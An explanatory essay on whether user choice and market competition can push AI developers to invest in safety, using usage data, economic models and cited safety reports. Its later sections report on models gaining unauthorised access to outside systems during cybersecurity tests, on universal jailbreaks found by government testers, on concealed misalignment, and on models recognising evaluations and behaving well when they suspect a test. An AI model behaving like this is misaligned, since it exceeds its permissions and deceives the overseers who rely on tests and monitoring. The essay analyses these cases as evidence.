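# Can market competition discipline AI developers on safety when users default to incumbents?

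## What it would take for users to discipline AI developers

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product that people talk to or delegate tasks to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. More than a billion people use one every week, and several large companies compete for these users. Economists use the term market discipline for the pressure on a firm to behave better because its customers would otherwise leave or pay less. For example, a restaurant that makes its guests ill soon loses customers, even without an inspection. The question here is whether the same pressure works on AI developers when there is a safety difference, meaning that one system or developer is more likely than another to harm users or other people.

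Competition could plausibly discipline AI developers on safety. Assistants do similar jobs, many are free, and a user can open an account with a rival in minutes. If customers value safety, competitors can advertise against a developer that neglects it. Not every customer has to monitor safety, because a developer offers much the same model to everyone. A careful minority that threatens to leave could therefore win protection for the rest.

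Most people cannot inspect a model, and many never compare assistants. They keep using an incumbent without making a fresh choice, because it leads the market or came with their phone or software. Some of the harm also falls on people who are not customers and so have no subscription to cancel. Competition may even make things worse where users enjoy model behaviour that is bad for them.

### Five conditions

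For a safety difference to change what a developer does, five things have to happen in order:

1. Users see the difference, from their own experience or because someone they believe tells them.
2. They prefer the safer system once they have weighed safety against price, ability and manner.
3. They know of an alternative that is good enough for what they do.
4. They actually move. This means getting past the default (the option a person gets by doing nothing), the switching cost (the money, time, effort or lost data that a move takes) and plain inattention, the failure to consider switching even when it would be worthwhile.
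5. Their departure costs the developer enough to change its conduct.

Even when many users notice a safety problem, few may leave, because some are lost at each step between noticing and switching. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of users notice a problem, half of those would prefer the safer system, 60% of that group know a suitable rival, and 20% of those who know one move. The developer loses 1.8% of its users. A campaign that made every user notice the problem would raise the loss only to 6% if nothing else changed. Real proportions would not be independent, since people who follow AI news closely are more likely both to notice a problem and to know the alternatives. Still, a remedy aimed at only one of these conditions can have less effect than expected.

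All five conditions concern leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the firm or to anyone who might put pressure on it, which he called voice. Exit costs a firm money but carries little information. OpenAI cannot tell from a lapsed subscription alone whether the customer disliked the price, wanted better code or worried about safety. A complaint gives the reason but costs the firm almost nothing, unless the person complaining might leave or other people are listening. The two are strongest together, as in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over a military contract. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the firm then loses its most persistent critics.

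### Three kinds of safety

"Safer" can mean at least three things, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

The most familiar kind of safety is protecting the user. An assistant harms its user when it gives dangerous medical advice, feeds a delusion, or is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Market discipline is most likely to work here because the person harmed is also the customer. But customers still have to recognise the harm, which is hard to do when they are the ones being flattered.

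Some safeguards protect third parties from fraud, harassment, hacking and other harms a user might commit with an assistant's help. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. Ordinary customers get little from these safeguards beyond a clear conscience, and may notice them only as irritating refusals. Customers who intend harm will prefer the laxer product.

Protection against large-scale catastrophe means, for example, preventing AI systems from helping someone make a biological weapon or from acting outside their developers' control. Users are among the possible victims, but one person's subscription barely changes the odds. Whoever switches developers bears the whole burden of switching, while everyone shares the benefit. Track records are also a poor guide to safety. If one developer's systems carry a 1% chance of disaster each year and another's carry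 a 0.1% chance, the riskier developer has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and the safer one has a 99.5% chance. Customers would learn almost nothing from seeing that both records were clean.

So users who punish a developer for bad health advice would not necessarily punish it for weak safeguards against bioweapons. Some may treat a developer's care in areas they can observe as evidence of its care in areas they can't, but this is reasonable only if the two tend to go together.

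### The market in late 2026

ChatGPT is the largest assistant by a wide margin. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its audience at 1.2 billion people a week in November, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), while Google said in August that Gemini had passed a billion a month. The gap is larger than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who open the product only once that month, many of whom a weekly count misses.

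Estimates of market share differ far more, from under half to more than four-fifths for ChatGPT, mostly because analysts count different things.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026), which counts unique users across mobile apps and the web, estimates that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* reports these shares and gives ChatGPT 1.1 billion monthly users, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion. That total probably adds together every assistant's audience, so that a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. If so, ChatGPT's share falls whenever its users try a second assistant, even if none of them leaves. The estimates are also rough. Gemini's share works out to about 660 million people, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 950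 million only two months later.

The marketing agency Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions (separate occasions of use) at six AI services in September 2026, or about 81%, and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The estimate covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, but not Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, explains that the agency counts sessions rather than users because many people use several assistants and it could not remove the duplicates. But web and app sessions are measured differently. A web session ends only after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight, whereas an app session follows actual use, so several quick glances at a phone may count as several sessions. That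 would favour whichever assistant people use mostly by phone. Graphite sells services to improve visibility in search engines and AI answers, and its chief executive, who wrote the study, acknowledges a financial interest in AI looking large.

ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) by Similarweb, a web-analytics firm. It had recovered to 56.4% by October, according to Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026). Similarweb figures cited by International Business Times put Claude at 11.7% that month, up from under 2% a year earlier, and at 14.8% in the United States. Website visits exclude apps, which have been growing faster, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Graphite estimated that mobile apps account for 83% of worldwide use.

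| Unit counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, apps and web | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | EMARKETER |
| Sessions at six services, apps and web | September 2026 | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Visits to chatbot websites | Autumn 2026 | 56.4% | about 25% | 11.7% | Qué!; International Business Times |

Much of the gap between 46% and 81% comes from how heavily people use each product. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. In the May figures, ChatGPT has 55% of the users among these three assistants. Weighting users by minutes raises its share to roughly 71%.

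None of the three measures captures the businesses that build a developer's model into their own software, or the AI features inside other products. The OECD.AI team gives the same warning about its own web-traffic figures in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. The gap may be growing. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, using polling for Epoch AI, that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Yet daily use of the main chatbot apps in the United States, excluding Copilot, fell 13.9% from its May peak by August, according to the September issue of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Some of the new use may be happening outside the apps being counted.

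User and session counts tell us different things about market discipline. User counts show how many people have at least tried a rival and so could turn to one. Session counts come closer to showing where people do most of their business, and part of OpenAI's income has depended on use since it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Neither count measures how many customers have left. Similarweb found that ChatGPT's share dropped 23 points while its total web visits stayed roughly flat, because the rest of the market grew. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that customers have left ChatGPT, let alone that they left over safety.

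### Two kinds of incumbent

ChatGPT owes its position to an early start and to habit. It launched in November 2022, four months before Claude and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). Its iPhone app came out in May 2023, nine months before Gemini's and a year before Claude's. Most of its users did choose it at one point. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reports that by September 2026 many consumers were settling into routines with a preferred chatbot.

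ChatGPT users' attachment to the app may weaken when they try a competitor. The July issue of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compares how much time people spent in their original chatbot app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. Claude users who added ChatGPT spent more time in their original app, as did Grok users who added ChatGPT or Claude. ChatGPT users who added Claude were the only ChatGPT group examined and the only group whose time in their original app fell, by 13.5%. The comparison has no control group, and people who download a second chatbot may be using AI more in general.

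Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI reach people through products they already have. Google can put Gemini into Android, Search and Gmail, Microsoft can put Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta AI sits in apps that billions of people use. A developer without such products can pay for placement in another company's. The usage of Google's own search features suggests how much placement matters. Similarweb found that AI Overviews, which appear automatically above search results, kept spreading, while AI Mode, which users must select, grew quickly and then levelled off.

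Wide distribution does not guarantee that users will stay. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000, before Microsoft merged it into the business version. Meta AI overtook Gemini in August to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States by daily users, with 17.7% against 17.2%, but Apptopia also reported that its users spent far less time in it than users of other chatbots, and that its churn, the rate at which users leave, had risen to 53%. These figures cover only standalone apps and exclude people who use the same assistants in a search page or a word processor.

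A user who is worried about safety but opens ChatGPT out of habit has to think of leaving, and can then do so without giving up anything else. Someone who encounters Gemini in Search or Copilot in Office may never have decided to use it, and avoiding it can mean finding a setting or giving up the larger product. Where departing users go also matters. Gemini took most of the web share that ChatGPT lost in the year to May 2026, and Similarweb attributes Gemini's growth to distribution that Google already owned. If users who quit ChatGPT over safety switch to whatever came with their phone, that hurts OpenAI but may not help the safer developer.

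Claude's rise shows that an assistant without an operating system or a social network behind it can still win a mass audience. Its share of daily chatbot-app users in the United States went from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4% in August. Safety, the product's abilities and marketing may all have contributed to the rise. Huang reports that Anthropic's American advertising spending in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly thirteen times what it was a year earlier.

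## How lost customers would change spending on safety

A developer that could make its assistant safer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost. If customers were its only concern, it would compare that cost with what it stands to lose by leaving the assistant as it is. A rough formula for the amount at stake each year is:

revenue at stake = N × m × a × v × r

- N is the number of users.
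- m is the margin per user, meaning a year's revenue from one user minus the cost of serving that person.
- a is the share of users who pay enough attention to consider switching.
- v is the share of attentive users who can see the safety difference.
- r is the share of those who see it who would leave over it.

The last factor also takes in preferring the safer assistant, knowing of one and actually moving.

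Suppose an assistant has 100 million users and earns a margin of $20 a year on each. Suppose also that 66% of users pay attention, in line with an estimate that 34% of search-engine users are inattentive. If 5% of the attentive users can see the safety gap and 20% of those would leave, the developer loses 660,000 users and $13.2 million a year. The 5% and 20% are guesses. With these figures, the developer would spend $10 million a year to close the gap, but not $15 million.

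| Change to the example | Users who leave | Yearly revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 660,000 | $13.2 million |
| All users pay attention (a = 1) | 1 million | $20 million |
| All attentive users see the gap (v = 1) | 13.2 million | $264 million |
| Everyone who sees the gap leaves (r = 1) | 3.3 million | $66 million |
| One attentive user in 1,000 sees the gap (v = 0.001) | 13,200 | $264,000 |
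| One in 100 of those who see the gap leaves (r = 0.01) | 33,000 | $660,000 |

One very low factor caps the total. If only one user in 1,000 can see the gap, the developer has at most $2 million at stake, even if every user pays attention and everyone who sees the gap leaves.

A low margin, m, can also weaken the incentive to spend on safety. If a free user costs more to serve than they bring in through advertising, m is negative, and the developer saves money in the short run when they leave. The developer may still want to keep them in the hope of selling them a subscription later.

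A larger user base, by contrast, gives a developer more reason to spend on safety. Because users share much the same model, the cost of making it safer hardly grows as their number rises, but the revenue at stake grows with it. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users instead of 100 million, the same assumptions would put about $158 million at stake. A small rival has fewer customers to lose, but it may win some of the leader's.

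### Quality that buyers cannot see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, examined markets where buyers cannot see quality at all, which corresponds to v = 0. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they refuse to pay 1. If the price falls, owners of the better cars in this group withdraw them, and the remaining cars are again worth less to buyers than the price. This continues until no cars are sold.

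People can see whether an assistant writes good code, so assistants will not vanish from the market in this way. Spending on qualities people cannot see is most at risk. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that pays for safeguards users cannot see may improve the reputation of AI in general, but it bears the full cost itself.

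People learn the quality of many products by using them. Economists call these experience goods, and their sellers have to think about repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to keep a seller honest without courts or regulators. They assumed very favourable conditions, in which buyers know who made the product, discover its quality after one purchase and tell all other buyers at no cost. All buyers then leave a seller who has cheated, so a, v and r all equal 1 after the first period.

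Sellers cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because they lose no profit when customers leave. To deter cheating, buyers have to pay a premium above cost whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium of $1 million a year is worth $20 million today, so it deters any deception that would bring in less than that.

Fiercer competition may not always protect users, because price wars and free plans shrink the profits that a developer would risk by cutting corners. A developer that loses money today may still expect large profits later, which it would also risk. Klein and Leffler also argued that a firm with many products has more to lose, provided that disappointed buyers drop its whole range. By this reasoning, Google has more reason to be careful with Gemini than a start-up has with its only product. But probably few people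 would give up Gmail because Gemini gave them bad advice.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium has to be. In the simplest case, it equals the interest rate times the money a seller would save by dropping to the minimum quality. Suppose careful safety work costs $5 per user per year more than the minimum, the interest rate is 10%, and users would discover after a year that a developer had cut this work. A premium of 50 cents per user per year is then enough to keep the developer from cutting it.

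The premium rises quickly as users take longer to discover a product's true quality. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the same paper, gives formulas for this. If users take five years to find out, the premium rises to about $3.05. If they have only a 10% chance of finding out in any year, it rises to $5, as much as the safety work itself costs. As that chance approaches zero, the necessary premium grows without limit. Reputation therefore offers little protection when buyers cannot judge a product's quality even after using it. Economists call such products credence goods. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of something that buyers may find difficult to judge even after purchase.

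In this model, a legal minimum standard makes reputation work better because it limits how far a cheating firm can cut safety. If the law required $3 of the $5 in safety work, the developer could save only $2 by cheating, and the premium in the last case would fall from $5 to $2. But a minimum standard also removes cheaper products that some buyers would have preferred.

### The customers a firm might lose

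Users differ in how much they care about safety and how readily they would leave. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence showed that a firm with some power over its price chooses quality to suit its marginal customers, the ones who are undecided about buying. Society would be better off if the firm considered what quality is worth to the average customer.

A hypothetical firm has 100 customers and could add a safety feature that costs $1 per customer. Ninety of them value the feature at $3 each but will stay with or without it. The other ten are close to leaving and care only about speed. The feature would give customers $270 of benefit for $100, but the firm spends the $100 on speed because the feature would not keep any of the ten, and raising the price to pay for it would drive them away.

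If the ten undecided customers are the ones who care about safety, the firm has a reason to add the feature, and the other ninety benefit too. Spence's result therefore implies that a careful minority can protect everyone only if its members are also ready to leave. A user who worries a lot about safety but has years of work stored in one assistant may have less influence than an indifferent user who changes assistants every month.

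### Developers that want to steer their users

Akerlof, Klein and Leffler, Shapiro and Spence treat quality as something that costs the seller money. But an AI developer may also want to influence what its users buy, believe or do. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, a user advised by several such developers in competition does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model, even when none of the developers fully shares the user's aims.

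In one example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Every company wants patients to recover, but each also favours its own drugs. If all the relevant companies offer a model, averaging the companies' goals cancels out the biases and leaves the doctor's own goal.

In general, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the developers' goals comes close to the user's. For every action x that the user might take and every possible state of the world s, they require that

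|w₁U₁(x, s) + … + wₖUₖ(x, s) + c − u(x, s)| ≤ ε

Here u measures how good the outcome is for the user, and U₁ to Uₖ measure how good it is for each of the k developers. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest mismatch that remains. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the developers' goals. The assumption is that the user's goals lie in or near this set, even if no single developer's goals are close to the user's.

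Each developer first commits to a model, and the user then learns how every model behaves. In the version that most resembles choosing an assistant, the user uses only the model that would give the best results on average. Collina and colleagues look at equilibria, where no developer can do better by changing only its own model. In every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1.

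To prove this by contradiction, suppose the user did worse than claimed. Any developer could then win the user over by releasing a perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium no developer wants to, so each likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The present outcome must then also score at least as well on any weighted average of the developers' goals. One such average nearly matches the user's goals, so the present outcome must be nearly as good for the user as the aligned one, which contradicts the assumption.

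Two other guarantees apply to users who consult all the models. The first gives the same bound if a perfectly aligned model could have led the user to the best action. The second allows for users who sometimes choose badly but choose better actions more often than worse ones. It adds error terms and requires the user's information and the models' information to overlap in a particular way.

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull assumption on several datasets. In one test, a language model rated films under 100 variants of a prompt. The best weighted average of these ratings matched human ratings more closely than the best single variant did, with a mean squared error about 71% lower. A similar test on 1,000 ethical scenarios reduced the error by about 52%, but it used another language-model prompt in place of a human. On real opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language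 models matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that different biases can partly cancel out, but they do not show that ε is small in practice. The theorem limits the largest mismatch over all relevant outcomes, whereas mean squared error is an average and can hide a few bad failures, which may be the cases that matter for safety.

The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six developers. Users always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases adding just a second developer improved their results considerably.

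The assumption is most likely to fail when developers share a bias. If every developer earns more when users talk to its assistant for longer, every weighted average of their goals gives some weight to longer conversations, and adding more developers with the same incentive does not change that.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim at the user's goals but miss at random. By their formula, 415 independent models would be enough for the errors to average out, given ten possible actions, ten states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, but the market has only a handful of large developers, and their errors may not be independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and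 may share vulnerabilities.

The user in these theorems is also far more diligent than most real people. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users draw correct conclusions from what the models tell them and use them in the best possible way. The existence of a second assistant doesn't protect a person who never tries one. The developers in the theorems care about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen. Real developers also want revenue, which could make them more eager to please the user, but the theorems do not cover this.

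Another difficulty appears when users want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, that a version of the guarantee extends to many users if developers can tailor a model to each one. If everyone gets the same model, competition can fail completely. A developer may withhold useful information from all users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

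### Harm to other people

Even where the theorems hold, they protect only the user. A perfectly aligned assistant, in this sense, would help a fraudster commit fraud.

Suppose a safeguard would cost $200 million a year and prevent $550 million of harm, of which $50 million would fall on the developer's own users. The safeguard is worth having. But even if all the users understood it perfectly and bargained as a single group, they would offer no more than $50 million for their own protection. Acting separately, they would offer less, because each could wait for the others to pay. Better information would not make up the remaining $150 million. Users would have to care enough about strangers to pay it.

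Some customers would pay something for the sake of others, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do. But Bengio and colleagues warn that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is AI that makes fake sexual images of real people. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, and they may not be customers of the company whose system made the images.

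### The cost of being slower than a rival

Competition can also raise the cost of safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would lose 660,000 users by ignoring the safety gap. If closing the gap delayed its next model and 1% of users left for a faster rival, it would instead lose a million users and $20 million. The developer would do better to release the unsafe model, even if the safety work were free.

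When users can switch easily, they can punish a developer for being slow as well as for being unsafe. Which effect is larger depends on what users notice, and new abilities are usually easier to notice than a lower risk of rare failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI developers, likewise argues that firms expect a lower return on safety research than on other investments.

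*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a model of the AI supply chain in which competition can lead firms to invest more in safety, but this requires customers who reward safety. Where customers mostly reward speed, a developer that would like to slow down may be unable to do so unless its rivals slow down too. Governments can add to the pressure to move fast, since many regard AI as economically and strategically important and fear falling behind other countries.

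### Whether fear of a disaster is enough

One reply is that developers have plenty of reason to avoid a disaster, whatever their customers notice. A company whose system caused mass harm could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of most of its business. Its executives and their families might be among the victims. This reply has some force, especially for a valuable company that expects decades of profit.

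Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a safeguard would let a company worth $500 billion cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. It would prevent $45 billion of expected harm a year. Even if the disaster would wipe out the whole company, the safeguard would save shareholders only $4.5 billion a year on average, so they would refuse to pay $10 billion a year for it. A struggling company has even less to lose and may prefer to gamble.

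The company might have to pay even less. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be divided among the developer, the business that built an application on its model and the person who used it. The reply also relies on developers judging the danger correctly, and those who underestimate it are the most likely to go ahead.

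Customers may also blame the whole industry for one developer's accident. Klein and Leffler observed that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm loses sales. If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally after an accident, the one that caused it would lose only $20 billion, and each of the others would lose the same amount, however much it had spent on safety.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of failure. People can tell OpenAI from Google, and the boycott of ChatGPT over a military contract targeted one company. But after a catastrophe, governments might restrict all advanced AI, whoever was at fault.

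Shared blame can also lead an industry to police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because a serious accident at one plant could threaten all the operators. The pressure came from other operators and the government. Households applied little of it because most could not choose which reactor supplied their electricity.

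## Which safety differences ordinary users can see

The share of attentive users who can see a safety difference, v in the formula above, depends on the difference. Almost all of them can notice that one assistant refuses more requests than another, but very few could tell that one would behave worse if it believed nobody was checking.

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) contrasts the experience qualities discussed above with search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay. The colour of a coat is a search quality, and the taste of a tinned soup is an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) adds credence qualities, such as whether an operation to remove an appendix was necessary. The patient cannot tell, because they feel the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

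An assistant has qualities of all three kinds.

| Safety property | What an ordinary user can observe | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and tone | Most of it, within a few conversations | Search or experience |
| Factual errors | Errors the user can check | Experience if checkable, otherwise credence |
| Data handling | Settings and written promises | Search for the promise, credence for the practice |
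| Behaviour in a crisis | Nothing until a crisis comes | Experience, at a high price |
| Resistance to misuse | Refusals of crude requests | Credence |
| Concealed misalignment | Usually nothing | Credence |

Trying a free assistant takes little more effort than reading about it, so tone and refusals are almost search qualities, meaning qualities users can judge before choosing a product. Factual errors are harder to spot, especially in the subjects where people most need help. A programmer quickly finds out that code does not run, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never learn that the answer was wrong.

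A user can read a developer's promise not to train on private chats but cannot check whether the developer keeps it. A person in a mental health crisis is badly placed to compare products, and relatives may see the conversations only afterwards. A healthy user could test a product by pretending to be in crisis, but a short test is a poor imitation of a conversation that goes wrong over several weeks.

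A casual test would miss differences in how well models resist misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got past the safeguards of every system it examined, but found that protection differed between companies. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. A user who typed in an obviously criminal request might have got the same refusal from both generations.

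A system with concealed misalignment has aims its developer did not intend but behaves well when it expects people to notice bad behavior. Ordinary use is unlikely to expose the problem, because that is when the system would appear best behaved.

### How many conversations it takes

Even a failure that any user would recognise can be too rare for users to compare. Take two assistants, A and B. A fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and B in 1 of every 100,000, so A is ten times as dangerous. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations at a failure rate of p is

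1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After 1,000 conversations each, 9.5% of assistant A's users and 1% of assistant B's will have seen something go wrong. About nine in ten users of A, the more dangerous assistant, will have seen no problem.

If a user initially thinks their assistant is equally likely to be as bad as A or as good as B, 1,000 conversations without a failure should lower their estimate of the chance that it is as bad as A only from 50% to 48%. Seeing a failure would raise that estimate to 91%, but few users will see one.

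A user who wanted to compare A and B properly would have to use both and count the failures. For small failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed with each assistant is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a statistical test, which are a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding one that does exist. To meet both standards, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times the typical error in measuring it, and 2.8 squared is about 7.85.

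| Failure rates compared | Conversations with each assistant | Time at ten a day with each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 and 1 in 100 | about 290 | one month |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 107,000 | 29 years |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 | 129 years |

So a keen user could find out which of two assistants makes more everyday mistakes, but not which is more likely to do something terrible. Developers would have replaced both models many times within 29 years. The table's figures also depend on users recognising every failure. If they recognise only one in ten, they need ten times as many conversations.

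Users as a group have plenty of evidence. If a million people each had 1,000 conversations, they would run into about 100,000 failures with A and 10,000 with B. But someone has to collect and count these cases, and usually only the developer has the records.

Even a developer can miss rare failures in its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents came from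 tests run without the usual cyber safeguards, so they do not show how often the models fail in customer use.

### Reading about safety instead

People who cannot learn about safety from experience could rely on what others publish. Developers release a system card with most major models, describing the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Some also publish longer arguments that the remaining danger is low. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic defends eight claims about misalignment before turning to other risks. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide to one part of it.

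These documents are hard to compare because each developer decides what to test and what to publish. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading developers consistently report how capable their models are but omit results for most safety benchmarks.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how many users read system cards, but research on software licences suggests that very few do. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A system card is more technical than a licence, and nobody has to click past one to open an account. If one user in 1,000 read closely enough to see a safety gap, the developer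 in the earlier example would have only $264,000 a year at stake.

A grade is much easier to use than a report, as with crash-test ratings for cars. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gives AI companies school-style grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

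The three leading companies are less than one letter grade apart. On "existential safety", the area that matters most for catastrophic risk, no company got more than a D+, and six of the nine got an F. A user who switched from ChatGPT to Claude because of the index would move from a company graded C+ or C to one graded slightly higher. The difference would be much larger for a user switching from Grok, xAI's assistant.

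The index grades companies, however, and an assistant from a well-graded company can still behave badly. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its model safer. Openness is valuable, but a parent choosing an assistant for a teenager might reasonably think the grade measured how safely the assistant behaves. eWeek suggests using the index to judge how well suppliers govern themselves rather than to rank products.

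Most people are more likely to learn of a safety problem from the news than from their own use. Reporters can tell millions of people about one serious failure, but readers can judge an assistant by that failure only if they know how many conversations it came from. Over a billion conversations, A and B would both almost certainly fail thousands of times, so a reporter could find a shocking example from either. An assistant with ten times as many users as its rival and a tenth of the failure rate would produce as many failures.

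Developers that look for their own safety problems can also get worse news coverage. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins that it found by searching its records. A less careful company with the same problems might have had nothing to report. Surveys of which developers people trust may partly reflect this coverage.

### The limits of expert evaluation

Users do not need to understand safety tests themselves if they can rely on specialists who do. The specialists, though, are often unsure.

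METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

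Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a customer who read all 186 pages of the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. But the reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

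METR had much more access for two assessments, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

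METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that competition can lead developers to withhold the information customers would need to compare them.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result may not hold in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected for this reason. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.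 AISI also found that several of the properties that let people or other AI systems catch a misbehaving model were weakening.

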